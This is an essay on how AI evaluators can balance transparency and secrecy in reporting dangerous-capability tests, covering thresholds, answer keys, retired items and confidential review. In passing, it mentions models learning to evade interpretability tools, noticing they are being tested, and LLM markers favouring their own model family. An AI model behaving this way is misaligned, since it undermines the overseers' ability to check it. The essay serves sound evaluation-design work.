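In the LessWrong post *Closed-Source Evaluations*, Jono (2024) argued that evaluators should tell a developer that its model failed but not what it failed. The post is mainly about interpretability tools, which researchers use to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. If a developer trains a model until such a tool finds nothing wrong, the model may only have learned to evade the tool. Jono also thought that failure should hurt a company, and that detailed feedback makes it useful instead.

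Reporting only a pass or fail would protect the test, but the developer might never find the fault. A developer could also still game the test by trying repeatedly. Suppose a model should fail, but each new version has a 20% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, a developer that submits ten versions has an 89% chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8^10). The evaluator would also have to limit the number of attempts.

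One commenter doubted that evaluators had enough power relative to developers to simply announce that a frontier model had failed, and thought this would take strong regulation and competent regulators. An evaluator that gives no reasons also asks the public to take its word against the company's. Another commenter preferred the term "eval test set", and Jono agreed. That term fits a narrower policy of hiding the questions but explaining how the test works.

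In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues find some support for secrecy in economic theory. Suppose an evaluator scores a model on honesty and on refusing dangerous requests. A developer that knows honesty counts for 90% of the score will put most of its effort there, but a cautious developer that knows only that one of the two will count for 90% will work on both. In an economic model by Ederer and colleagues, this kind of uncertainty can work better than the best fully open scheme when the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

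Truong and colleagues acknowledge that such results depend on the assumptions. Openness can be better if companies respond to it by improving their models. But in the example, the evaluator needs very little secrecy, since it could publish both subjects and hide only how they are weighted.

### What each part of a report gives away

| Part | What readers gain | What publication gives away |
|---|---|---|
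| **Claim tested** | They can see whether the result supports the conclusion | Very little, since the developer usually knows it already |
| **Threat model** (who might cause harm, and how) | They can judge whether the test is relevant | The subject to train on and, if very detailed, ideas for attackers |
| **Type of task** | They learn what the model had to do | A style to imitate in training |
| **Tools and settings** | They can judge whether the evaluator got the best out of the model | Ways around the safeguards, if the evaluator used any |
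| **Sample items** | They can see how hard the test is | A template for writing similar questions |
| **Full items** | They can repeat the test and look for faults | The test itself |
| **Answer key** | They can find marking errors | Answers to memorise, some of them dangerous |
| **Scoring code** | They can check how answers became scores | Hidden rules and loopholes |
| **Scores per item** | They can see which questions decided the result | The model's weak points, if the developer can identify the questions |
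| **Transcripts** | They can check for cheating, refusals and signs that the model noticed the test | The questions and often the solutions |

The claim and the threat model are the easiest parts to publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), written with advice from 23 experts, including people in government and at AI companies, proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. One of its invented examples describes the threat as a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. This description shows readers which attackers the test is about without giving instructions for an attack.

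McCaslin and colleagues also want evaluators to say which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In another invented example, a score below 60% rules out expert-level help with laboratory problems. An evaluator who sets the threshold before the test can't move it to suit the result, but if the evaluator also publishes it then, the developer learns which score to stay under. The evaluator can instead give the threshold to a third party before the test and publish it with the result. A developer will then know the threshold for the next model, unless the evaluator changes the test.

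A score can be almost meaningless if the evaluator doesn't publish the **tools and settings** used. OpenAI reports that in one of the AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% of the documents they examined reported how much effort the evaluators had put into drawing out a model's abilities. Their outside coders often disagreed about how to classify the documents, so the findings should be read with some caution.

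Evaluators should usually publish a test's budget, because knowing it does little to help a developer game the test. They should usually withhold working jailbreaks, which anyone could use.

**Sample items** need more care. *M-GATE* (2026), a language test, publishes 10 to 20 grammar items per language, all from a set never used in the live test. McCaslin and colleagues allow heavy redaction. In their example of a biology question, they black out the pathogen and nearly all of the answer, but leave the format visible and state that the question is of about average difficulty. A sample misleads readers if it is much easier or harder than the rest of the test, so the evaluator should explain how it chose the sample.

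An evaluator can describe the **answer key and scoring** without releasing them. It can report who wrote the key, whether other experts checked it, and how many questions it threw out because the experts disagreed. If a language model marked the answers, McCaslin and colleagues want the evaluator to name it and say how often it agreed with human markers. This matters because models have given higher marks to answers from their own model family.

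*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing models' scores on each test item, which would let outsiders look for patterns that suggest contamination. It treats these patterns as a reason to investigate further and allows different release rules for different tests. An evaluator with a secret test could give each question a random number and publish only those numbers and the scores. Outsiders could then compare models on question 37 without seeing the question, but they couldn't tell whether it was fair.

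### Publishing the method but not the items

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and publishing its design, including what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, the American university admissions exam. Its owner, the College Board, keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI evaluators need stricter secrecy because a developer's servers receive every question in full, whereas a student remembers a few at most.

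Truong and colleagues are unclear about whether scoring methods should be public. They list the rule for matching answers to the key as private content, but elsewhere they include scoring criteria in the design that evaluators should publish. A sensible compromise is to publish the general marking rules and withhold the detailed rubric for each question.

Another team can use a published design to write its own test. If both tests lead to the same conclusion about a model, that is better evidence than getting the same result twice from the original questions, because a flaw in those questions would affect both runs. The second test would cost a lot, especially if it needed biologists to write it.

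A developer can also use a test's design to game it. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) warns that developers can still optimise too heavily for a kind of task even when a test pairs public questions with private ones. ISED adds that developers can generate new training data from released questions, and concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. It says evaluators still disagree about how much to withhold. Evaluators could also vary the format of the private questions within the published design, so that a model trained on one format gains less.

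### Showing the full material to someone else

ISED proposes different levels of detail for three audiences. The public would get enough to understand the result. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material under controls, and the developer could get detailed findings, including weaknesses it needs to fix.

Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, an evaluator can leave out a dangerous detail without losing marks if it shows that detail to an independent body, such as a government institute, and the body confirms this in the report. *Excess Separability* (2026) suggests that test writers set aside a random share of the questions when they write a test, as a comparison set for contamination checks. They would either release these questions separately or give them to researchers who promise not to pass them on.

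A reviewer doesn't have to read the whole test to find widespread faults. If 10% of the questions are faulty, a reviewer who checks 30 at random has a 4% chance of finding none (0.9^30). The reviewer should publish how many questions it checked and how many faults it found. If it says only that it is satisfied, readers have to trust its judgement as well as the evaluator's.

Each reviewer also adds a risk that the test will leak. Another evaluator will usually have the right expertise, but it may be a competitor or may hope for access to the same developer's next model. A regulator doesn't need the developer's goodwill in the same way, but if it keeps its own methods secret, it is open to the Cato Institute's complaint. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to let embedded evaluators publish where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff. Second reviewers need the same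 freedom, because otherwise the public may never learn of their disagreements.

### Publishing retired items

An evaluator about to replace its questions can publish the old ones. Outsiders can then check the answer key, see whether the sample items were typical, and repeat the test on any older models still available.

Delayed publication of test questions comes too late to affect the decision to release the original model. It also gives developers a large set of realistic practice questions, which is a serious drawback if the next version of the test uses the same design. Evaluators can't publish questions that contain dangerous knowledge, and they have to keep private any questions they still use to compare old and new versions. NIST, the US standards agency, often keeps the data from its face-recognition tests secret even after an evaluation is over.

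Publishing a random sample of the retired questions would reveal less than publishing all of them and still let outsiders estimate how many were faulty. The evaluator should commit in advance to a date for retiring the test. Otherwise, it could avoid scrutiny of a poor test by never retiring it.

### Can a developer contest a test it can't see?

Secret tests can contain mistakes, as FrontierMath did. McCaslin and colleagues add that a marking scheme can be too rigid, for example by rejecting a correct answer in different units. Developers can't challenge such errors without seeing the questions.

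On a test of dangerous abilities, however, many of these errors help the developer. Suppose a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, but the answer key is wrong for 10% of all questions. The model will score about 72%, because it loses marks for some correct answers. If the evaluator treats a score of 75% or more as dangerous, the model will look safe and the developer will have no reason to complain. A right of appeal would therefore mostly correct the errors that hurt the developer, such as a marker counting harmless answers as dangerous.

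A confidential review could deal with both kinds of error. The developer and evaluator would agree on an independent expert, who would promise both secrecy before seeing the questions, answer key and transcripts. The developer could send the expert general complaints, for instance that its model handles a certain tool badly in the evaluator's software. The expert would look for these problems and report only the number of errors and a corrected score.

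The expert has to check both the answers marked right and those marked wrong. Suppose a model scores 60% on 200 questions. The expert reads all 80 answers marked wrong and finds that 16 were right, which would raise the score to 68%. The expert also reads a random 40 of the 120 answers marked right and finds that 2 were wrong. That suggests about 6 errors among the 120, so the best estimate of the true score is (120 + 16 − 6) / 200, or 65%. At ten minutes per answer, the review would take 20 hours, which is feasible even before a release. Long agent tasks would take much longer to review.

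If the developer still objects, the evaluator can publish the disagreement alongside the score. McCaslin and colleagues already ask that reports describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. The developer can make some objections without seeing the test questions. For example, if the evaluator has published its method, the developer can argue openly that the test measures the wrong thing, and other researchers can judge whether the developer is right.
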